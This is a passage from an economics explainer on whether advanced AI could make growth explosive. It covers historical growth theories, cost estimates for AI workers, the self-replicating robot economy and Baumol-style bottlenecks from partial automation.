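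Patents cover only some ideas, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more and be getting scarcer. But if their conclusion is right, the usual explanation of the slowdown is wrong. That would be a problem for the AI argument, because millions of AI researchers might produce plenty of inventions while something else, such as regulation or weak competition, kept growth down.

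### Other explanations of the Industrial Revolution

Economists such as Douglass North and Daron Acemoglu see institutions as the main cause of the speedup. People invest and invent more when courts protect their property and rulers can't seize the proceeds. A common version of this explanation begins with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the crown.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, find that this date is too late. They estimated English productivity from wages and population. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450 and wages rose, then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which couldn't have happened if productivity had grown much in between. Their estimates of productivity growth are zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5%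 a decade from 1810 to 1860. Institutions may still have mattered, since the possible earlier causes they suggest include the decline of feudalism, along with printing, the Reformation and overseas trade.

These estimates also fit poorly with the feedback theory. World population rose by about half between 1300 and 1600, so Kremer's simple model implies that the growth rate of technology should have risen by about half too. In England, it rose from undetectable to 2% a decade. However, Bouscasse and colleagues note that the slow growth implied by Kremer's figures for 1200 to 1500 is within the margin of error of their own estimates, and growth can change much faster in one country than in the world as a whole.

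They also attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land, an input the economy couldn't expand. Steam engines ran on coal, so energy no longer depended on fields and forests. Labour is such an input today, so AI could have a similar effect by reducing the need for it, even if the feedback from people to ideas is weak.

Unified growth theory tries to explain stagnation, take-off and falling birth rates with one set of equations. In the version by Oded Galor and David Weil, a growing population gradually speeds up technological progress, and faster progress makes education more valuable. Parents then have fewer children and educate them better. In this model, a larger population still produces more ideas, but much of modern growth comes from better-educated workers rather than more of them.

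Garfinkel, who defends the idea of a one-off transition, concludes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the feedback model probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. He bases this on what he calls a shallow reading of agricultural history. Kremer himself suggests that the settlement of new land may have added to early population growth. In a comment on Garfinkel's post of the same title, Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that all the great accelerations are over. He adds that he knows of no simple set of equations that would generate growth in episodes.

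### What if labour becomes reproducible again?

The feedback theory makes the clearest prediction about advanced AI. Davidson expects more ideas to raise output, which pays for more AI systems, which find more ideas. Growth would accelerate again if the returns outweighed the rising difficulty of research. No demographic transition would stop it, because a firm that gets richer has no reason to want fewer AI workers.

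Unified growth theory supports the same conclusion. Human parents have to choose between having more children and educating each one better, but a copy of a trained AI system has all the original's skills from the start.

If institutions are the main cause, more workers aren't enough. Growth would depend on whether laws and markets let firms use them, and could differ greatly between countries. Kremer accepts that institutions may matter more than population over short periods and in comparisons between countries, but expects these differences to average out over thousands of years. Forecasts about AI cover decades, which is too short for that averaging.

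If the Industrial Revolution was a singular event, another acceleration would need causes of its own, which AI might or might not supply.

Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to institutional theories, which makes them less confident in explosive growth. They still find the AI argument persuasive even if the feedback theory is wrong about history, because the argument also follows from how production works today. Their position is reasonable, but it relies on models that economists have tested only in economies where people do most of the work.

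## Could AI workers make growth speed up again?

In standard growth models, AI workers could make growth speed up again. If machines can do nearly all the work that people do, an economy can use its output to build more workers, and growth accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find. How soon growth would become explosive depends largely on what an AI worker costs, which is much less certain.

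### From robots to increasing returns

Davidson imagines Google announcing AI robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. The labour supply would then be the number of people plus the number of robots. A country could spend its output on more robots, so more output could again lead to more labour.

If the country builds an exact copy of every factory and staffs the copies with robots, output doubles. Economists call this the replication argument. The copies can use the same designs as the original factories, so if the country also improves those designs, all the factories become more productive and output more than doubles.

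One objection is that machines have been taking over human work for the past 150 years, while growth per person in the leading economies has stayed at about 2% a year. Davidson replies that this automation was slow and partial. For explosive growth, AI would have to automate much faster and across a very wide range of tasks, including research and putting new technology to use. If people still had to do a few essential tasks, those tasks might slow everything else down.

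### How hard can research get before the argument fails?

Erdil and Besiroglu express the argument in two equations. If AI does all the work, workers are a kind of machine, so output depends only on technology A and the stock of machines K:

Y = A × K^β

Technology improves through research spending I:

growth rate of A = constant × I^λ ÷ A^φ

β measures how much output rises with more machines, and it equals 1 if the replication argument holds exactly. λ measures how much extra spending speeds up research, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. φ measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances (the previous section called this β).

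Suppose output grows at a steady rate g, and constant shares of it go to machines and research. Machines and research spending then also grow at g. For technology to grow steadily too, A^φ has to keep pace with I^λ, so technology grows at (λ/φ) × g. Adding the contributions of technology and machines gives

growth rate of output = (λ/φ + β) × g

This equals g only if λ/φ + β is exactly 1. If the sum is below 1, growth fades. If it is above 1, each 1% increase in output leads to more inputs, which eventually raise output by more than another 1%. Growth then accelerates and, in the model, reaches infinity in finite time.

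For the whole US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu take a λ/φ of about 0.32 from the research of Bloom and colleagues. Growth therefore accelerates if β is above 0.68. If β is 1, doubling machines and research spending eventually multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5.

The condition also helps explain why growth isn't accelerating now. Without AI workers, an economy can accumulate machines but not labour, and machines have an exponent of only about 0.3, so the sum is 0.62. AI workers would add labour's exponent of 0.7, raising the sum to 1.32.

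So the falling productivity of research is a weaker objection than it first seems. If β is 1, any value of λ/φ above zero meets the condition. Inputs in fixed supply, such as land, are a bigger problem because they lower β. If they had an exponent of 0.1, β would be 0.9 and the condition would still hold, but only if machines can replace land as easily as this kind of formula assumes.

Davidson discusses one model in which increasing returns don't speed up growth. In the economist Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020), a growing market attracts new firms, which spread research spending so thinly that growth stays constant. Davidson gives the model some weight but doubts two of its implications, that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity.

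The condition shows that growth would accelerate, but not how quickly. With λ and β both at 1, the growth rate in Erdil and Besiroglu's model eventually rises with output to the power of 0.24, so doubling output multiplies the growth rate by only 1.18. An economy that started on this path at 3% a year would take about 124 years to reach 30%, and its output would by then have grown 13,000-fold. For explosive growth this century, AI workers would also have to raise the growth rate sharply near the start.

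### What could an AI worker cost?

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument concerns this initial jump and assumes no technological progress at all. Output is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L now includes AI workers and A is constant. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on AI workers, at c dollars each, and on other machines. Growth is fastest if 70% of investment goes to AI workers. Ignoring wear and tear, the growth rate is then

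g = 0.54 × A × s ÷ c^0.7

To find A, they use US figures for 2019: output of $20 trillion a year, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. Setting g to 30% gives

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

An economy could pay $150,000 per AI worker and still grow at 30% if it saved all its output, but only about $15,000 if it saved a fifth.

Their estimate of the actual cost happens to be $15,000 too. They start from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, whose best guess was that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 computing operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar's worth of AI chips could do about 2 × 10^18 operations a year at 2023 prices. Dividing the brain's yearly figure by the chips' gives $15,000, so 30% growth would need a saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country.

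This leaves out wear and tear, even though Erdil and Besiroglu base their price on a chip that lasts three years. In a footnote, they say that if equipment loses 30% of its value a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%. That is much harder to reach than 20%, though some East Asian countries have saved that much.

The price also looks too low. It is based on a $30,000 chip that runs at 40% of its full speed and uses $30,000 of energy over three years. At those figures, each AI worker would cost about $19,000 for the chip alone, or $38,000 including energy.

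The required saving rates are then 23% and 38%, before accounting for wear and tear. Erdil and Besiroglu describe their assumptions about energy and running speed as conservative, so the lower rate may be closer to the truth.

The estimate of the brain's computing power matters even more:

| Operations per second for one worker | Cost at 2023 prices | Saving rate needed, no wear | With 30% wear a year | With 30% wear, at projected 2026 prices |
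|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | $1,500 | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| 10^15 | $15,000 | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| 10^16 | $150,000 | 100% | impossible | impossible |

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices if the brain needs 10^16 operations a second, a figure within Carlsmith's range. The last column assumes that the price of computing kept halving every 2.5 years, the pace they cite, which would cut their $15,000 figure to about $6,500 by 2026. Heavy demand for chips could have kept actual prices higher.

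All these figures assume software that gets as much work out of each operation as a brain does. AI software could be more or less efficient than that. Erdil and Besiroglu see no reason why brains should be the limit, and point out that a company can train one excellent system and copy it, which it can't do with an excellent employee.

Many jobs also involve physical work, so AI would need robots to do them. Erdil and Besiroglu put industrial robots at around $100,000 each and leave them out of the calculation. If every AI worker needed one, the cost per worker would be $115,000 and the required saving rate would be 83%, even ignoring wear and tear. Mass production could make robots much cheaper.

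Growth also falls to roughly 60% of what the formula gives if investment takes about three years to become working equipment. This delay would turn 30% growth into 18.5%, and the economy would have to save twice as much to get back to 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless think the effect is small enough to ignore.

The calculation shows that AI workers could be cheap enough without any new technology beyond the AI itself, but not that they would be. The result becomes more favorable as computing gets cheaper, with each halving of c raising the growth rate by 62%.

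### Earlier and later models

Cheaper computing drives growth in a 2001 model by Robin Hanson, the economist who described history as a sequence of growth modes. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, AI is expensive at first and does only the jobs where it has the greatest advantage over people, but it eventually does most jobs as computing gets cheaper. Annual growth rises from 4.3% to about the rate at which computing improves, which Hanson put at 40%.

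*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a wide range of such models and finds that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, has dramatic effects across them. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also models the development of AI itself. Spending on computing determines which tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and output pays for more computing, though investing very quickly costs extra.

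The agreement among these models is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of them assume that machines can replace people in nearly everything. Once a model has no scarce input left, fast growth follows almost automatically.

Davidson gives a probability of more than one in three that his robots would lead to explosive growth, after allowing for the objections. Other authors often quote his figure as 30%, but they disagree about what it is the probability of. Erdil and Besiroglu report it as the chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) instead reports a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time for such growth by 2100. Multiplying this second figure by Davidson's one in three gives only a little over 10% for explosive growth by 2100.

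### Automating AI research first

AI might speed up AI research long before it can do every job. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) begins with a prediction that this would be enough for explosive growth, because automated researchers would work out how to automate everything else.

The simplest version of this feedback needs no new chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who improve the software further. In the notation used above, research effort is now proportional to A, so

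growth rate of A = constant × A^λ ÷ A^φ

Growth accelerates if λ/φ is above 1. This requirement is stricter than the one for the whole economy because the number of chips is fixed, so software improvements alone have to overcome diminishing returns.

Researchers estimate λ/φ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the ratio above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and inputs both triple each year, so the ratio is exactly 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is not yet clear from this evidence whether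 the ratio is above or below the threshold of 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is without assuming full automation. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

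Tadepalli separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI gets out of each chip, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself. With the degree of substitution he uses, AI that can do half of all research tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, however efficient it became, because people would still have to do the other half. In his simulations, self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of cases, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80%.

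The quality and number of chips could also increase. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that feedback would sustain acceleration at about 50% through software alone, 65% through chip technology and 80% through chip production.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such effects in one model. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if the two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In the simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. As with other predictions of infinity, the date shows where the model breaks down, but the simulation suggests that a little automation elsewhere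 can greatly strengthen the effect of automating software research.

### Why better AI might not mean much more output

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which help produce everything else. AI might become very good at making training code run faster because a computer can check the result within minutes. Managing a hospital gives much slower and less clear feedback. Narrow capabilities could then improve faster and faster while broad capabilities and GDP grew no faster than before. Narrow progress might still improve broad capabilities, for instance if AI researchers discovered how to make systems learn new jobs from very few examples.

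More efficient algorithms may also be of little use without more chips. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals computing power multiplied by either algorithm quality or computing power, whichever is smaller. If computing power stays at 100 while algorithm quality rises from 50 to 1,000, capability only doubles, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising algorithm quality above 100 adds nothing until more chips increase computing power.

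Ord points out that when A stands for efficiency in these models, its growth means more AI labour of the same quality, so he calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards this as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But he shows that output can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If each round takes three months and doubles efficiency, efficiency rises sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential.

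The link from AI capability to GDP is the least measured part of the argument. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence of how much an improvement in AI raises output. If better AI does not raise output, the economic feedback in these models disappears and only the software feedback remains.

### Would more AI workers make people richer?

Erdil and Besiroglu raise an objection to their own argument about the AI workforce. If the world's population doubled, output might eventually double too, but the average person would be no richer. A hundredfold increase in AI workers might likewise produce a hundred times as much of the same things, but with no extra people to consume them. A family that already has enough to eat wants better things rather than a hundred dinners, and better things may require new technology.

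They reply that incomes already differ enormously, even within rich countries. Raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over, using only goods and services that already exist. Natural resources might run short, but no more so than if a larger human population consumed the same total.

The reply is convincing for the first years of explosive growth. Much of what wealthy people buy is the work of other people, such as private tutors and cooks, and AI workers could do that work for everyone, though they couldn't provide everyone with a house on the best beach. At 30% a year, output would rise tenfold in nine years and a hundredfold in eighteen, so existing luxuries would not absorb the growth for long. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth becomes much harder if AI can't speed up research.

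## How fast could machines build more machines?

If robots could run mines, factories and power plants without people, the economy would grow as fast as its machines could copy themselves. Published estimates of how long each doubling would take range from a few months to about five years. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how much each machine produces and how much of that output people reinvest, and in whether they start from today's economy.

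### The formula for self-reproducing capital

Suppose an economy has capital K, which includes robots and computers as well as buildings and machines. It produces output Y, saves a share s of it, and loses a share δ of its capital to wear each year. Capital then grows by sY − δK, and dividing by K gives

growth rate = s × (Y ÷ K) − δ

Since no human workers are involved, output can keep pace with capital, so this is also the growth rate of output.

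Rich economies have capital worth about three years of output. If they save 25% of output and lose 5% of their capital to wear each year, the formula gives growth of 3.3% a year, about the same as world growth today. So replacing every worker with a machine would not by itself make growth explosive. To grow at 30% a year with the same saving rate, an economy would need capital worth about 0.7 years of output. Each dollar of capital would then have to produce 4.2 times as much as it does now.

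| Capital, in years of output | Growth if saving 25% | Saving 50% | Saving 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 12% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 28% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 66% | 138% |

With today's capital requirements, even an economy that saved everything would grow at just under 30%. The growth rate also stays constant unless technology, the saving rate or the rate at which machines wear out changes. According to *Eureka all day long*, an article on the economics of AI, Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models reaches the same conclusion about full automation without new technology.

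Cheap AI labour could raise output per machine. A factory that now runs 40 hours a week could run for nearly 168. Firms could also assign more workers to each machine, or return to methods that need fewer machines. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital. If σ is 1 and capital has an exponent of 0.3, a 4.2-fold increase in output per machine requires nearly eight times as much labour per machine. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour raises output per machine at most 3.3-fold. At a 25% saving rate, growth would then be at most 23%.

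Saving could rise too, because robots could staff extra factories. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, as Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

### Estimates of the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes robot factories that build more robot factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two rough calculations in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The most detailed estimates come from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series on the forum LessWrong by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

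| Estimate | Method | Starting stock | Doubling time | Most sensitive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Time for robot factories to copy themselves with current physical technology | Industry already expanded by AI-directed human workers | About 1 year at first | Robots can do all the physical work |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories | Factories need 2 years to copy themselves and use 75% of their capacity to do so | Any size | 2.5 years | Time needed to build a factory |
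| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robots | Compares a robot's earnings with its price | Any size | Under 6 months | Robots keep earning today's wages |
| Binder, maximum growth | Industry purchase and equipment data | An economy already concentrated in heavy industry | 1.2 years, or 2.2 with consumption | Share of output reinvested |
| Binder, transition | The same data | The US economy, with about $50 trillion of fixed assets | 4–5 years, then about 2 | Hours that machines run |

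Binder starts from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Steel mills need electricity and machinery, for example, and machinery makers need steel. He adds the equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out. He then finds the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same maximum rate when the economy reinvests everything. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate this rate.

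If labour were free and factories ran the same hours as today, output would double in 1.1 years. By the formula above, that corresponds to capital worth about 1.5 years of output, half the usual figure. The figure is lower mainly because the fastest-growing economy needs few houses, shops and hospitals. Construction and machinery make up 37% of its output, compared with 6% in the US today.

Running factories around the clock shortens the doubling time to about 0.8 years. Including the cost of robots and computing raises it to 0.9 years, and allowing for costlier mining and energy and for construction delays raises it to 1.2. If people also consume a substantial part of output, it rises to 2.2 years, or growth of 38% a year. Under the same assumptions but with today's operating hours, growth is 26% a year. Even in a fully automated economy, then, passing the 30% threshold depends on operating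 hours and saving.

In the series, making robots ten times as expensive and requiring ten times as much computing lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Growth would still be fast, but the difference is substantial. Binder, however, writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly the present US economy could reach these growth rates. It measures progress by energy output because energy is the slowest essential industry to expand. With half of output saved and a half-year construction delay, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Growth averages about 17% a year until the first doubling and 35% a year between the first and second.

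A simpler calculation in the same part shows why even a small initial investment could eventually have a large effect. Suppose investors put a share i of the existing economy's output into a separate, fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it produces. If that sector can grow by itself at rate λ and needs κ years' output worth of capital, total output doubles after

(1 ÷ λ) × ln(1 + λκ ÷ i) years

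Investing 13% of GDP would double output in about five years, while investing 0.1% would take about twelve. Investing 130 times less adds only about seven years because the doubling time depends on the share invested only through its logarithm.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that output could double every four to eight months if factories changed their methods to suit cheap labour. US industry in 1947 used more workers and less equipment than it does now, and its maximum growth rate was more than twice as high. Binder is most confident about the savings from eliminating offices and other things that exist only for human workers. With these savings alone, output would double in about nine and a half months. The faster estimates also require cheaper, less durable equipment or old production methods, and Binder is less sure how far either would work.

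MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a $100,000 robot works five times as many hours as an employee earning $50,000, so it brings in $250,000 a year. After $25,000 of annual running costs, it pays for itself in just over five months. But this calculation leaves out the factory the robot works in, and the robot's earnings would fall as robots became common. In Binder's model, robots pay for themselves in six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double because it also has to build everything the robots use.

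These estimates are not independent. Davidson commented on Binder's series, and the other two works come from researchers at the same institute, Forethought. Like most earlier growth models, the estimates all assume that machines can do nearly all the work. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

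Averages for whole industries can also hide a scarce component. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip production might be too complex to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, but conceded that his data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector. A sector's small size isn't a good answer to this objection, because even a cheap part can stop production if nothing can replace it.

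### AI-directed human workers

Before robots are ready, AI could speed up physical production by directing human workers. It could use a headset to show an untrained worker which cable to connect next, then check the result through a camera. Davidson and Hadshar think AI-directed human labour could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.

That looks optimistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse put industry at about a quarter of world employment. Even if everyone else moved into industry, its workforce would only quadruple, so a tenfold rise in output would still require each worker to produce 2.5 times as much. Binder's series finds that plants at the 90th percentile produce roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. It attributes about a third of such differences to things AI could plausibly provide, such as better management and skills. Closing that part of the gap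 would raise output by about 17%, so most of the increase per worker would have to come from new technology, more equipment or longer hours.

Directing people better mainly raises the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate, because the number of people is limited. But it could help build the first generation of capable robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to design the robots and manage the people who build them, so growth would speed up gradually at first. Binder thinks that factories might employ more people during this boom, and that physical goods would become more expensive while investors competed for machinery and construction workers.

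### Robot production in 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a very low level. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000.

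Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives figures for the first half of the year ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments above 40,000.

Some robots are already about as cheap as Binder's calculations require. He assumes $30,000 for a robot body, and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of almost $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Even if all that revenue came from humanoids, they would have averaged about $31,000 each.

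But these robots can't yet do what Binder's model requires. Denain and Rivière find that most humanoids do little useful work, and that customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Counterpoint attributes most of the third-quarter increase to robots serving the public in places such as parks and shops. One of AgiBot's robots performs tea ceremonies at a theme park, which doesn't help produce more robots. Robotic arms do much more of the manufacturing, but their production, about 570,000 a year, doubles only every eight years.

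Denain and Rivière also think that if robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. The current supply of precision reducers, the gears that let small motors move heavy limbs, is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Binder's transition model has 20 million robots about four years after full automation, which would probably require production near the top of Denain and Rivière's range. So full self-reproduction would be several years away even if a capable robot went on sale today.

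### The fastest expansions on record

Some industries have grown as fast as these models predict, but whole economies have not:

| Expansion | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 5 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 13 months |
| World solar capacity since 1976 | 3 years |
| Total US output, 1940–1944 | 5 years |
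| An Asian economy growing at 10% a year | 7 years |

The wartime production figures from Denain and Rivière show how quickly factories can expand when money is no obstacle. But wartime industries could take workers, materials and buildings from the rest of the economy, as when American car factories switched to making military vehicles. Even so, it took four years to build the synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. An economy in which every industry doubles each year can't rely on such transfers for long, although robots would keep it from running out of workers.

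The fastest sustained national growth came from Asian economies catching up with richer countries. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, one participant accepts that their double-digit growth makes another acceleration more plausible. But he or she points out that people don't usually attribute that growth to a sudden increase in intelligence.

Solar power may be the best comparison, because its expansion has lasted almost five decades, mostly in peacetime. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that installed capacity has increased more than 100,000-fold since 1976, or about 27% a year. Explosive growth, as usually defined, would require the entire world economy to expand slightly faster than that.

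## Do the tasks that machines cannot do limit the whole economy?

Most of the fast-growth models described so far assume that machines can do nearly all the work. If people still have to do some essential tasks, output can grow only as far as those tasks allow, however productive the machines become. The limit depends on how many such tasks remain and whether people who lose other work can move into them. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks this issue largely explains why AI researchers expect so much more growth than economists do.

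### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, wanted to explain why theatres, universities and city governments kept getting more expensive. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and nobody wants the players to go faster. Factories, by contrast, keep finding ways to make an air conditioner with less labour. In his model,

output of the slow sector = a × L₁

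output of the fast sector = b × L₂ × e^(rt)

L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of workers, a and b are constants, and r is yearly productivity growth in the fast sector. Workers can change jobs, so musicians' wages have to keep up with factory wages. Since musicians don't become more productive, the cost of a concert relative to the cost of an air conditioner rises at rate r, without limit.

What this does to growth depends on the buyers. If they spend a constant share of their income on concerts, they get ever fewer concerts for each air conditioner, and the fast sector keeps growing. Baumol thought this had happened to stately homes and hand-made furniture. But if they insist on the same ratio of concerts to air conditioners, more and more workers have to become musicians. The economy then grows at

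growth rate = r ÷ (1 + K × e^(rt))

where K is the initial ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers. Suppose half the workers start in each sector and r is 2%. Growth begins at 1% a year and falls to about 0.5% after fifty years, when 73% of workers are in the slow sector. If AI raised r to 30%, growth would begin at 15% but fall to 1.4% within ten years. In both cases, total output can never more than double.

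Actual economies lie between these extremes. William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on US industries from 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). Industries with slow productivity growth became relatively more expensive, and their output fell relative to the rest. Buyers did not shift away from them enough to offset the higher prices, so these industries' share of the economy rose, which slowed overall productivity growth. This happens when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is between zero and one.

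### Nearly complete automation with modest growth

In Baumol's model, slow activities stay slow forever. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, instead let machines take over one task after another. If f is the share of tasks that people still do, output is

Y = A × [(1−f)^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + f^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

with ρ = (σ−1)/σ as before. They assume that σ is below one, so every task is essential. Economists call such tasks weak links, because the scarcest ones limit total output.

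Two forces then pull against each other. Automating another task raises the share of income that goes to machines. But as machines multiply, what they make gets cheaper, and buyers spend a smaller share of their income on it. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, the two forces can balance, and output eventually grows at

growth rate = θ ÷ (1 − σ)

With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives annual growth of 2%, and growth is still 2% after 300 years, when machines do 95% of all tasks. In a simulation with 2% growth, Aghion and colleagues find that machines' share of income levels off at about a third. People still earn about two-thirds, even though they do a share of tasks that shrinks toward zero, because their work is scarce.

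Radiology may be a small example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so software that helps with scans can make the rest of their work more valuable.

Growth is modest in this model partly because automation is slow and partly because of the weak links. By the same formula, automating 15% of the remaining tasks each year would produce 30% growth, provided the economy could build machines fast enough. In a footnote, Aghion and colleagues note that if automation is fast compared with investment, machines' share of income can approach 100%. Growth then depends on how quickly machines accumulate, as in a fully automated economy. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models automation as dependent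 on accumulated data. It finds that when tasks are complements, the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect and raises capital's share of income.

Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. If σ is below one and machines can do only a fixed part of research, human researchers still limit progress and growth doesn't explode. If σ were exactly one, automating a large enough part of production and research would be enough to make growth explode. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

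### How much would partial automation raise output?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if machines suddenly became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula follows from the production function. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so a task's contribution to Y^ρ shrinks to zero as its output grows without limit. Y^ρ therefore falls to 1 − s of its former value, and raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the formula.

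Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by 2%. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would raise output by less than 1%. They estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% when σ is 0.3 (they give the figure as 18%). Even if this happened within one year, growth would not reach 30%.

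Erdil and Besiroglu get a far larger number from a similar production function. If f is the share of tasks that machines can't do cheaply, they multiply output by

(1 ÷ f)^(1/(1−σ))

Automating 90% of tasks with σ at 0.5 then raises output a hundredfold. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only tenfold for the same case.

The two formulas make different assumptions about what happens to workers whose tasks are automated. In a simple example, an economy has ten equally important tasks with one worker on each, and machines take over nine of them and produce unlimited amounts. If the tenth worker carries on alone, as Jones and Tonetti assume, output rises tenfold, because with σ at 0.5 an abundance of everything else partly makes up for the scarcity of the last task. If the other nine workers join the tenth, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, the last task also gets ten times as much labour, which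 raises output by another factor of ten. The results differ by a factor of 1/f whatever σ is.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | Workers and other inputs move? | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | No | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| Software (2%) | Yes | 1.03× | 1.04× | 1.08× |
| Cognitive work (a third) | No | 1.2× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| Cognitive work (a third) | Yes | 1.8× | 2.3× | 5.1× |
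| 90% of all tasks | No | 2.7× | 10× | 1,000× |
| 90% of all tasks | Yes | 27× | 100× | 10,000× |

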